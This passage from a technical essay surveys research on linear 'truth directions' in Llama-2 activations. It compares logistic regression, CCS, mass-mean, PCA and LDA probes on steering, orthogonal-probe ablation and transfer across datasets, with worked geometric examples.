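| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Llama-2-70B | In the same direction |
| Cities and their negations | Llama-2-13B, early layers | In opposite directions |
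| Cities and their negations | Llama-2-13B, layer 12 | In roughly perpendicular directions |
| Cities and their negations | Llama-2-13B, later layers | In the same direction |

Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models and earlier layers represent something like close association between words. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated in both "Paris is in France", which is true, and "Paris is not in France", which is false. If association varies more than truth does, true and false statements separate in opposite directions in the affirmative and negated datasets. If both vary a lot, the two directions look perpendicular. In larger models and later layers, truth would account for more of the variance.

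Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest one reason a model might learn a general truth feature. They trained a one-layer transformer on data where true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false ones with false ones, so detecting whether earlier statements are true helps predict later text. The model first memorized individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly. This result does not predict how much variance the truth direction will have.

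### Changing a statement's apparent truth

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether moving activations along a probe's direction changes how the model labels a statement. They prompted the model with statements that translated Spanish words correctly or incorrectly, and had it label each one true or false. They added the probe's direction to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones.

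In the table, 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model treated false statements as true with the same confidence it has in true statements, or the reverse. Marks and Tegmark trained these probes on statements about cities and their negations.

| Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
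| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

Across all four training sets of true and false statements, the mass-mean direction had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, although the three kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well.

Part of this advantage may come from the size of the shifts. Marks and Tegmark scaled each shift so that it would change the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. The length of the shift is the distance between the average true and false activations multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the probe and the mass-mean direction. A probe 60 degrees from the mass-mean direction therefore gets a shift half as long as the mass-mean shift. Repeating the test with shifts of equal length would show how much the direction itself matters.

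A large effect also does not prove that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark computed a mass-mean direction from unrelated text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. In the 13B model, its effect was 0.70 from false to true and 0.54 from true to false, although such probes classified true and false statements poorly overall. Truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 for the Spanish translations, which may explain the effect.

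### Twenty accurate probes and one decisive removal

Roger's post *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* describes an experiment that seems to rule out a single truth direction. Roger trained 20 CCS probes in sequence, requiring each probe's direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds when Roger trained on all the datasets together. In UnifiedQA, removing the first direction reduced accuracy from 92% to 91%.

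Roger then removed just the mass-mean direction from the original activations. Accuracy fell to about 50%, both for CCS and for supervised probes.

The four-statement example shows how both results can hold. If we remove the best classifier, (0.8, −0.6), the remaining scores lie along (0.6, 0.8). The true statements score 1.6 and −0.4, and the false ones 0.4 and −1.6, so a threshold can still classify three of the four correctly. If we instead remove the mass-mean direction, (1, 0), only the second coordinate remains. Its values are 0.8 and −0.8 for both the true and the false statements, so no threshold does better than chance.

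Removing the mass-mean direction makes the averages of the two classes equal. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues showing that, when the averages are equal, the best linear predictor under any of the usual loss functions gives the same output for every input. A nonlinear classifier might still separate the classes. Removing any other direction leaves some of the difference between the averages, which another linear probe can use.

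The same reasoning extends to 20 probes. Suppose the truth direction *t* is spread equally over 20 perpendicular directions, with equal noise in each, and the signal *a* is six times the noise's standard deviation. Each of the 20 directions has a cosine of only 0.22 with *t* but classifies 91% of questions correctly, because each picks up part of the same signal. The direction *t* itself makes almost no errors.

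The rank of truth is therefore ambiguous if an accurate probe is enough to define the truth direction. At most one of 20 perpendicular probes can lie within 45 degrees of the first component, so using one of the others would change how prominent truth appears. The mass-mean direction is a better reference because each labelled dataset has only one. But if it is spread over many components, we learn little from its rank and more from the fraction of its length in the first *K* components.

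Roger also argues that finding the model's beliefs would take more information than Burns had suggested, because combinations of the 20 directions often work as well as the individual directions. Just choosing which of the 20 to include in a combination takes 20 bits.

Burns replied that the number of directions matters less if they all sort the texts in roughly the same way. Accurate probes must do this to some extent, since two probes that are each 91% accurate must agree on at least 82% of the questions. But they could still disagree on new kinds of questions, where nobody has labels to choose between them.

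### Transfer to other questions

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one set of statements and tested them on others. In Llama-2-13B and 70B, probes trained on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations, whether they used logistic regression, CCS or the mass-mean direction. Mass-mean probes did worse than the other two in the 7B model but about as well in the larger ones.

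Mallen and colleagues ran a harder test with the same design as EleutherAI's experiment. They trained probes on easy questions in the truthful "Alice" contexts and tested them on hard questions in the untruthful "Bob" contexts. Their scale sets 0% at the performance of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers and 100% at the performance of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. All the methods in the table use contrast pairs.

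| Method | Training data | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| Mass-mean | Alice's easy questions | 72% |
| Top component | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Top component | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 36% |
| CCS | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 15% |

The mass-mean direction transfers better than the top component on average, but not on every task. The top component recovers 92% of the gap on addition, where mass-mean recovers 87%. It recovers only 37% on the task of judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, where mass-mean recovers 67%.

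Training on all the questions hurts both unsupervised methods, CCS more than PCA. The mixed data may contain a strong feature that competes with truth for the top component, since the models have learned to produce Bob's wrong answers as well as Alice's correct ones.

The blog post *How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) makes a broader comparison, covering eight kinds of probe, 18 datasets and ten layers of Llama-2-13b-chat, about 1,500 probes in all. It scores a probe on each dataset by dividing its accuracy by that of the best probe trained on that dataset. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes had an average score above 80%. The best was a mass-mean probe trained on DBpedia topics, with 92.8%.

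These percentages look more impressive than they are. If the best probe on a dataset is 95% accurate, random guessing between two answers would score 53% on this measure, and a score of 80% would mean 76% accuracy.

Most methods differed little in performance, though supervised ones generally did better. Subtracting each question's average activation from the activations of its answers before running PCA significantly improved PCA's performance. With two answers, this leaves half the difference vector and its negative, so PCA gives the same components as an uncentred decomposition of the differences. As described, the procedure does not remove a constant effect of the answer word, so the result may understate what PCA can do with per-answer centring.

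LDA transferred worst of the eight methods, although it beat the plain mass-mean direction on the dataset used for training. Marks reported the same pattern in a reply. Mallen and colleagues also found that LDA recovered less of the gap than mass-mean (60% compared with 69%) when both used only the activation at the end of the prompt.

The four-statement example suggests why. LDA's direction is (0.8, −0.6) because this cancels the topic's effect in the training data. Suppose the topic is constant in a new dataset, but another feature adds or subtracts (0, 2). The mass-mean direction, (1, 0), still classifies every statement correctly because the new feature does not affect the first coordinate. Along LDA's direction, truth changes the score by ±0.8 and the new feature changes it by ±1.2, so the new feature determines the sign and accuracy falls to 50%.
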